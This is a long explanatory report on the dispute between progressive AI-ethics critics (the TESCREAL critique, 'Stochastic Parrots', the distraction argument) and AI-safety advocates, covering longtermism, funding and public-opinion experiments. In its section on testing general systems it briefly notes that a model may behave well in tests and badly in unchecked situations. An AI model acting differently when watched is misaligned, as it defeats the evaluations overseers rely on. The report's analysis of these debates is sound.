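# Progressive and AI-ethics critiques of longtermism, and what they cost AI safety advocates

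## Who are the two camps, and what would count as a cost?

Two groups of researchers and campaigners want tighter control over artificial intelligence, and they have quarreled in public since about 2020. One group warns that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. The other works on harms that AI systems already cause, including face-recognition software that fails on dark skin, automated decisions that deny people loans or jobs, surveillance, and the badly paid labor behind the products. Members of the second group have attacked the first for its philosophy, its donors and its closeness to the technology industry. The quarrel matters politically because safety legislation usually needs Democratic votes, and Democrats often consult the universities and advocacy circles the critics come from.

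In this report, "safety advocates" are groups and people who press for policy against catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. The "AI-ethics community" is the researchers and advocates who work on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labor exploitation and concentrated corporate power. Neither name is neutral. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that if "safety" covers only extinction, a biased policing tool doesn't count as a threat to the safety of the people it flags. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose widening the term to cover every harm from AI, but they also find that safety researchers tend to reserve it for catastrophes from future systems. Most people in the dispute still use the narrower meaning.

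### From the size of the future to AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good per dollar or hour, and some of its largest donors fund work on AI risk. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. Ordinary long-range planning on climate or poverty covers decades, perhaps a century. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) explains that longtermists take seriously the effects of present choices thousands or even millions of years from now.

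In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further and hold that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. At that rate $100 buys a fortieth of a life, and any rival use of the money has to beat that.

Next they estimate how many people are still to come. Their cautious figure is 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion), which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives in each century. The expected number is much higher if there is some chance that people settle other planets or that conscious digital minds come to exist, and their main estimate is 10²⁴.

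Greaves and MacAskill argue that some outcomes last, in reply to the objection that almost nothing anyone does now will still matter by then. Extinction is permanent, since humanity would not evolve a second time. A world controlled by a superintelligent machine, or by a dictator who used one to entrench his rule, might also last, because software can copy itself and does not age. An action that shifts the odds between such outcomes has effects that last as long as the outcomes do.

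They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century at 0.1%, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tend to give. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully aimed spending would prevent one in a hundred of those catastrophes. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so each $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 would save 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets.

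On that same cautious estimate, pandemic preparedness (0.02 lives per $100) and further asteroid tracking (0.00003) both save fewer lives per dollar than bednets. The argument therefore rests almost entirely on AI, where the evidence is weakest. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there are no hard data on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the one-in-a-hundred figure is their own estimate. They also concede that the case may depend on giving very small probabilities their full weight, which many philosophers reject.

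A person can fear AI without considering the far future. About eight billion people are alive now. If the catastrophe would kill them all, the same billion dollars saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is more expensive than bednets but roughly comparable. If the risk is 1%, the bottom of the experts' range, the price falls to $1,250, which is cheaper than bednets. This calculation still relies on a shaky guess about what the money can do, but it no longer depends on the far future. So plenty of safety advocates are not longtermists, and much of their worry would remain even if longtermism were refuted.

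### The AI-ethics community and the break with Google

The AI-ethics community formed around studies of automated systems that treated groups of people unequally. The best known is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three looked accurate on average, but they misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

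Work of this kind led ethics researchers to their own view of what goes wrong with AI. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, which leads the machine to pursue something its makers did not intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes ethics researchers as tracing it to institutions whose old inequities the machine absorbs and spreads, and as asking whose interests the objective served in the first place. Ethics researchers therefore favor regulation, outside accountability and a say for the people affected.

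In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a paper usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". They objected to the energy the models consume and to training text too vast for anyone to check for prejudice. They also compared a language model to a parrot, arguing that it strings words together by probability without grasping what they refer to, and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

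*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* has about 8,000 citations, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an opinion piece hostile to the parrot view. The piece gives versions of that view from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*. This is decent evidence that the view has reached left-wing intellectuals but weak evidence about legislators, and according to the same piece, left-wing politicians are more willing than the magazines to take AI seriously. Bender holds that training on text alone could never, even in principle, teach a model what words mean, so no improvement in performance would count against her view. Many who repeat the claim treat it as a forecast of what models will be able to do, and as a forecast it has done badly. But to anyone who believes it, a warning that such a model might overpower humanity sounds absurd,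 or like advertising.

Gebru's job at Google ended in a dispute over the paper before it was published. She and Mitchell led the company's ethical AI team. Late in 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She replied with conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company did not meet them. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored too much relevant research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 the company fired Mitchell, alleging that she had broken its security rules. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and, with the philosopher Émile Torres, wrote the paper that gave the critique of longtermism its acronym, TESCREAL.

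The affair left a grievance that is still part of the argument. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that researchers suffered professionally for raising present harms, often at companies that now invest in the other camp's concerns or at least claim to take them seriously.

### How far apart the camps are

The division became widely visible in March 2023, when ethics researchers criticized an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Press coverage has since tended to divide everyone into two camps. Bristow and colleagues think this is misleading, but they do find real differences, mainly about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.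 The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

To measure how separate the two research fields are, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Some 83% of collaborations stayed inside one camp, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. These figures probably overstate the divide, because the study sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had matched terms from both fields. Co-authorship also isn't direct evidence about lobbying, where groups that would never write a paper together can sign the same letter.

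The two camps are closer on policy than their rhetoric suggests. Neither trusts AI companies to regulate themselves, and according to Bristow and colleagues, they support many of the same proposals. An alliance between them is a realistic goal, so missing the chance to form one would be a real loss.

### Who pays for each side

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety has come through one grantmaker, long known as Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes so far (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Other donors are joining. They contributed more than $200 million in 2025, Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research center on philanthropy.

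Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director gave mostly practical reasons: the organization now served many donors, outsiders confused it with better-known groups, and it had given up much of the radical transparency that "Open" once advertised. The post does not mention effective altruism, though the chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith in 2026 that the effective altruist label carries "a lot of baggage". Still, the stated reasons don't support treating the new name as damage done by critics on the left.

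Its spending on AI has grown very fast, from under $30 million a year when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, also lists expected 2026 giving of $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI. The digest's expected sums total nearly $1.8 billion, but many are guesses and some money appears in more than one row.

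The AI-ethics community relies more on older, general-purpose foundations, and its total funding is harder to estimate. In October 2025 ten of these foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* also lists education, the arts and the protection of creators' work as priorities, so only part of the money will reach people who study biased systems. Even the full pledge averages only $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

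Single grants differ even more. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a first pooled round of $8 million, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Another $10 million was to follow through an open call. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organization called Resolution, is twenty times that first round. The foundations also make grants outside the pool, so the true gap is narrower than this comparison suggests.

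### What counts as a cost

In this report, a cost is an identifiable loss of support on the left. For example, an organization might refuse to endorse a safety group's bill, or a congressional office might stop meeting with the group. A lawmaker might oppose the bill, or rewrite it to remove its provisions on catastrophic risk. A civil-rights organization might stay out of a coalition it could have joined, or progressives might oppose a candidate whom safety advocates support. A Republican who kills the bill because he thinks regulation helps China does not count, because his opposition has other causes.

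Disagreement alone is not a cost. Suppose a safety group asks a Democratic congresswoman to support a bill that would make AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities. At the hearing, she complains that talk of doom distracts from software that screens out Black job applicants. She then votes for the bill, so the group has lost nothing despite the unpleasant hearing.

Now suppose she gives the same speech and votes no. The group has lost a vote, but the speech doesn't show why. An AI company plans a data center in her district, its lobbyists have visited her office twice that month, and its executives have given to her campaign. The critique may have changed her mind, or she may just as easily have used it as a respectable reason for a vote she was going to cast anyway.

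Her record can help separate the two. If she opposed similar bills before she encountered the critique, the critique did not start her opposition. If she supports a bill against biased hiring software despite the same company's opposition, she probably meant what she said at the hearing. If she votes against that bill too, the company's influence becomes the better guess. It is harder to tell why a meeting never happened, because staff who find a group cranky rarely say so in writing and just leave the email unanswered.

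## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and does it hold?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined it to name what they see as the ideology behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that could do most of the mental work people do. Both had been using the word since 2023, and their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they came up with it while Torres was editing the news site's series on present-day eugenics.

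Torres used to belong to the movement. In an interview with the magazine Mindplex, Torres recalls encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacking it in an early paper. Torres then spent about a decade working in favor of longtermism. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, published in Truthdig, Torres recounts warning on social media in December 2019 that wide acceptance of longtermism would end in catastrophe.

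The letters run roughly in the order in which the movements appeared:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance with indefinitely long lives or entirely new senses.
- Extropianism adds that humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
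- Cosmism, in its modern form, is close to extropianism; its name goes back to a Russian movement of the nineteenth century.
- Rationalism here means the community that grew up around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and blogs such as LessWrong, whose members try to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism and longtermism are the movement and the moral view that the previous section described.

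Most of these definitions follow Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a June 2024 critique in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. According to Jaiswal (2025), whose *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes their paper of the same title, they divide its history into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its followers wanted to encourage people with desirable traits to have more children and stop the "unfit" from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

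Transhumanism links the waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957 and, according to Globaia's guide to the paper for general readers, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes were passed down with the ideas. As evidence they quote offensive statements by leading figures, point to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his writing on race and intelligence, and stress how much the whole community cares about IQ.

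The same people also turn up in several of the movements. Elon Musk, for instance, called a longtermist book by William MacAskill a "close match for my philosophy" in 2022. Gebru and Torres count Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the current and former billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or share their vision of the future. They say such men have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

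On this account, the movements share a promise of paradise. *TESCREAL*, a later reference-work entry by Torres, describes a vision in which posthumans spread through the universe and a superintelligent machine does the "paradise-engineering", a phrase Torres takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Believers in this vision think utopia is probably out of reach without AGI, so they want to build AGI as fast as they can while making sure they can control it.

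The critique's final step groups "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, with "accelerationists", who want it sooner, though the press usually presents them as opponents. Gebru and Torres call the apocalypse and the utopia two sides of the same coin, because both camps think AGI will decide humanity's fate and many of those who warn about it still think the utopia is worth the risk. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of links from Gebru's institute, quotes Torres on effective accelerationism and effective altruism: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported that Torres still saw the two sides as members of one family.

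Gebru and Torres grant that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, and that some don't realize how close they are to them, but claim that the ideologies drive the AGI race anyway. The best evidence for this causal claim is how the laboratories started. DeepMind's founders, for example, reached Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. It is much less clear that ideology keeps the race going now. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies have made AGI central to their sales pitch to investors. If money sustains the race, it would continue even if every executive lost interest in posthumans.

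### Does bad ancestry discredit a view?

An idea's origin in eugenics does not by itself discredit it. Galton, who gave eugenics its name, also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show that a lender or an employer discriminates. DAIR's reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but nobody there concludes that a statistical audit of a biased program is worthless. Galton's aims are a good reason to check whether his methods still carry his assumptions, such as the habit of ranking people on a single scale. The methods should then be judged by what that check finds.

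Gebru and Torres looked for evidence that these attitudes survive, so that claim matters more than their claim about the movements' ancestry. The quotations they found are real and count against the people who said those things. Reporters later found that a self-described "liberal eugenicist" had attended a conference at a venue that has also hosted rationalist and longtermist events, which reflects badly on whoever drew up the guest list. But this evidence doesn't support Gebru and Torres's description of the attitudes as "pervasive", because a collection of quotations can't show how common they are among the many thousands of people in seven movements, or whether they are more common there than in finance or medicine. That would take a survey with a comparison group.

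The descent from eugenics is also uneven. Bostrom, one of longtermism's founders, describes himself as a transhumanist. But effective altruism owes at least as much to the philosopher Peter Singer as to transhumanism. Singer argued in the 1970s that people in rich countries should give far more to people in poor ones. Torres's own reference entry names nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a second root of the movement, alongside eugenics. Someone who only wants AI companies to test their models before release may not draw on any of these traditions.

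Two critics on the left, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, also argue that the TESCREAL philosophies have mixed ancestry. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favors both human enhancement and progressive politics, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt. In a June 2023 essay, they called the attack on TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory lumping together philosophies that contradict one another. They repeated the argument in a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are we living in fast times*, which also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

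The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair. Gebru and Torres work from published writings and reported donations, and their argument doesn't require a secret plot. But the tradition Hughes and Sennesh speak for complicates the critique. J. D. Bernal, a British physicist and Communist, imagined space colonies and human brains in mechanical bodies in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), decades before Silicon Valley existed. Socialists as well as billionaires have held such hopes, so you can't infer much about a person's politics from them.

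The critics' own ideas can be traced to their origins, too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the charge of "secular religion" to Christian arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about postmillennialism, the doctrine that a golden age will come before Christ returns. Even if the post is right, theological origins would not weaken Torres's criticism, just as eugenicist origins do not weaken longtermism.

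To show that warnings about AI are mistaken, a critic has to challenge their assumptions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) does this by reviewing the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. This is slower than linking the warnings to an embarrassing intellectual ancestor, but it could help settle whether they are right.

### One label for opposing lobbies

Brennan's essay is hostile on the whole, but Brennan thinks the label is useful in one way, as a name for beliefs that opponents in the AI debate share. Yudkowsky expects AGI to wipe out humanity and wants research to stop indefinitely. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks AI will be the best invention in history and that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both believe that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that minds descended from ours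 should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as seen by a medieval peasant, who would first notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech. An outsider to arguments about AI in San Francisco is in a similar position, and the label helps them identify what all sides take for granted.

The TESCREAL label is close to useless to a legislator who needs to know how the parties differ. If a moratorium on AGI research came to a vote, Yudkowsky would vote for it and Andreessen against. Torres, as Brennan points out, also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and would vote with Yudkowsky. The label is just as confusing when applied to funding. DAIR's reading list includes a cryptocurrency tycoon's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute as a "TESCREAL donation", but the news story it links to describes the recipient as a nonprofit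 pushing for strict safety rules on AI. A reader who knew only the label would expect the gift to support Andreessen's side.

Torres answers that the two sides disagree about means and timing. Many doomers would welcome AGI if they could be sure of controlling it, and some have helped to build it because they thought careful people should get there first. This is true of several of the movement's leaders, so it's fair to ask where they would want to stop. But the two sides' lobbying still isn't interchangeable, because the effect of a law requiring safety testing doesn't depend on its sponsor's hopes for the future.

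It is also untrue of many others. Brennan notes that effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, while Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has remarked that he has never met a cosmist, though he is supposedly great friends with them. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* argues that the label attributes the worst aspects of anyone in the bundle to everyone in it.

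Supporters of effective altruism and transhumanism have an obvious interest in saying so, but some scholars with no such stake agree. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions in talk about AGI, lists Gebru and Torres among the skeptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. The philosopher Seth Lazar told RNS that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about omitted history.

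The historical argument is stronger when it is narrower. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces what he calls "up wing" politics, the wish to overcome every natural limit, from early forms of transhumanism to the techno-utopian and authoritarian ideas now gaining influence. That lineage leads to people who want fewer restraints on technology, so someone campaigning for an AI pause doesn't obviously belong in it.

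Recent writing has mostly stretched the label further instead. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, groups former employees who became whistleblowers with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that their warnings of extinction conceal reactionary aims. (A later section discusses whether such warnings help the companies.) Maréchal (2026), writing for officials in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes AGI as a class of "inorganic, sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings" and the belief in it as cult-like. Some enthusiasts do talk that way, but people can fear a capable machine without believing it would be omniscient. An official who took this as a description of safety advocates' views would be badly prepared for a meeting with them. The left is also no longer alone in using the label. In October 2026 the Catholic magazine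 *Crisis* published *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), which treats TESCREAL as a rival religion that imitates Catholicism.

### Torres's case against longtermism

Torres attacked longtermism before the acronym existed, and the attack can be judged without it. Torres objects to how longtermism counts lives. If extinction would prevent trillions of births, the deaths of the eight billion people now alive become the smaller part of the tragedy. Torres concludes that, by this reasoning, we would have to do everything possible to bring those future people into existence, even if that meant neglecting or harming people today. Torres also asks what means anyone would rule out if the goal is paradise.

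The numbers bear out the worry about where the reasoning can lead. Take Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) would then save a billion lives in expectation:

10²⁴ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁹

Someone who only added up expected lives would value that imperceptible change in the odds as much as the lives of a billion people alive today. Most people would rightly call this monstrous.

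Longtermist philosophers mostly think so too. Brennan points out that they treat such cases as paradoxes and look for ways around them, and that thought experiments with repugnant conclusions are common in academic ethics. Greaves and MacAskill's argument that people ought to act for the far future applies only where doing so would break no serious moral constraint. The movement's institutions also hedge in practice. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs in order to do good, and the large funders split their money between helping present and future people.

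So Torres has found a defect in the crudest form of the view but has not shown that its adherents act on that form. The most troubling case is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned it and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. Both statements could be true even if a habit of reasoning in expected values made the fraud easier to justify. Neither the condemnation nor his criminal conviction settles whether it did.

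The defect also has less to do with AI than Torres's essays suggest. The paradox arises only when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous number of lives, and people who worry about AI usually think the probability is substantial and the date close. As Brennan notes, hardly anyone has reshaped their life around a one-in-a-billion chance that AI arrives within two centuries. By the bednet comparison in the previous section, a 1% risk already justifies the spending for the sake of people now alive. If the risk were negligible, most safety advocates would work on something else, so the dispute is a factual one about the size of the risk.

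Torres also fears that longtermists will neglect climate change. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction, and argues that a consistent longtermist should take that risk seriously enough to consider a temporary ban on airplanes. Longtermists believe other threats are more likely to end humanity, so they don't campaign for a ban. They may be wrong, but they give climate change lower priority because of how they estimate the risks, not because of longtermism itself. Most of the people climate change will hurt haven't been born yet, so anyone who wants sacrifices for the climate already gives future people considerable weight, as Torres does.

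Brennan then criticizes Torres's call for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and for an end to economic growth. Brennan lists what technology and growth have achieved, starting with the steep fall in child deaths, and adds that many disabled people would die without devices such as ventilators. Enforcing a worldwide moratorium on AI, Brennan points out, would take the same threat of force for which Torres criticizes Yudkowsky. This is a good argument against Torres's program but not a defense of longtermism, since a critic can identify a flaw in a theory and still have a worse theory of their own. Brennan also goes too far in concluding that the dispute is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, because by Brennan's own account a large part of it is about how likely AI is to kill people.

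### Testing a machine that has no set purpose

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society has reposted, they write that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". To test a product, an engineer has to know what it is for. A bridge has a maximum load, and a drug treats a named disease at a stated dose. The face-classification programs in *Gender Shades* each had one job with a known right answer, so Buolamwini and Gebru could count the errors for each group. A system that is supposed to do anything has no defined set of jobs to test.

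Gebru and Torres argue that if nobody can say what a system is for, nobody can say which uses are inappropriate. They add that general systems need so much training data that their makers don't document it and may not understand it, which makes unsafe output harder to foresee. Training also takes a great deal of energy, and they argue that the environmental damage falls mainly on groups that are already badly off. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. A program that translates between two named languages would qualify, and so would one that looks for tumors in a single type of scan.

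One claim in the TESCREAL critique is that AGI has no agreed definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* emphasizes this and quotes the phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" from OpenAI's charter. The phrase is vague, but that isn't much of an obstacle to testing, because companies release particular models, and testers can examine them whatever they are called.

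The other claim, that a general model has no limit on its uses, is much harder to answer. The usual reply is that testers can look for specific dangers, such as whether a model will help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. These tests can reveal important problems, but even if a model passes them all, testers have checked only for the dangers somebody thought to list, and users will do thousands of things that nobody listed. The argument therefore counts against certifying any general model as "safe", but not against a law that requires tests for named dangers.

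A narrow purpose doesn't make a system safe. The programs tested in *Gender Shades* were narrow and still performed poorly on darker-skinned women, and someone could build a well-scoped system to design poisons. But a narrow purpose does let outsiders find and prove failures, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

Giving up general systems would also mean losing their benefits, and that loss grows as they improve, because one model can now help both doctors and programmers. Gebru thinks the loss would be smaller than the industry claims. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports her view that the giant data centers aren't really necessary. How much narrow tools could replace is an empirical question, and it would be a better subject for research than Galton's intellectual descendants.

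Brennan writes mostly about Torres and doesn't address the scope argument. The objections to the bundle don't affect that argument, because a general model would be just as hard to test even if accelerationists and doomers had nothing in common. Many safety advocates already worry about a version of the same problem, that a model may behave well in tests and badly in situations its testers never checked. Some also share the paper's conclusion and want companies to build capable but narrow tools instead of AGI. Their reason is fear of losing control, whereas Gebru reached this conclusion after auditing products that didn't work for everyone, but they could all ask a legislature for the same restriction.

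## Does talk of extinction risk draw attention and money away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that people who warn about existential risk take attention and money away from work on the harms AI causes now. It reached a wide public in spring 2023, when safety advocates published two open statements about ten weeks apart.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them, and also raised questions about propaganda and lost jobs. Their proposed remedies included watermarks for synthetic media, outside audits and legal liability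 for harm. The letter has 31,810 signatures. Its first footnote, on the risks of AI, begins by citing "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the center of Gebru's break with Google.

The paper's four listed authors did not welcome the citation, and on March 31 they published a reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote, in a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted the same day. They pointed instead to the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us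 don't ..."

The four critics agreed with part of the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said they had proposed some of its recommendations in 2021, including the one on watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. So their complaint was mostly about emphasis and what readers and officials would remember.

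The second statement, on May 30, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a single sentence. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bender replied that the signatories were shouting "Look a monster!" In June the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editors, quotes that line.

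Bender's answer is partly an accusation about motive, which the next section covers. The claim about effects can be judged separately, because people's sincerity doesn't determine whether they distract others.

Calling extinction risk a "distraction" also assumes that it deserves less attention than present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes this assumption explicit, arguing that sixty years of warnings have produced no empirical support for existential risk, while bias and lost jobs are plain to see. Because that argument rests on what has not happened yet, it has to be made again for each new generation of models. And if the risk is real, moving some attention to it is sensible, even if other causes get less. Whether attention moves at all is a narrower question, and both sides should be able to agree on how to answer it.

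### Taking the argument apart

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer those discussions toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

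For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did. Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than talk of extinction does, and more investment could pay for work on present harms too. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that *some* distraction is possible. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

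Their version of the argument also relies heavily on what companies do, though the critics could make a simpler point. People and institutions have limited time, so attention to one subject leaves less for others. Whether this matters depends on whose time it is. Public concern, news coverage, research, donations and lawmaking are separate cases, and the argument could be true of some and false of others.

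### Public worry

The best direct test of this question on the public is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people from an online panel between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

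Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, it also made them rate AI as slightly more capable (by 0.18 points) of causing immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That rating should have fallen if the reading had distracted them from those harms. The third experiment did not clearly repeat the rise. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

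One result fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The published P value implies a margin of error around that last figure from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A handful of headlines might therefore lower people's concern a little, but a large drop is unlikely.

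A bigger limitation is that participants could rate every danger a ten, while a legislator who schedules one hearing has to leave another out. The first two experiments did include a ranking task and a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings in their published test of the distraction argument. They also tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, which may differ from the effect of years of news.

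In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes cautiously concluded that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily losing sight of current ones. Some safety advocates went further. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, reported that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true", although she had checked only one version of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

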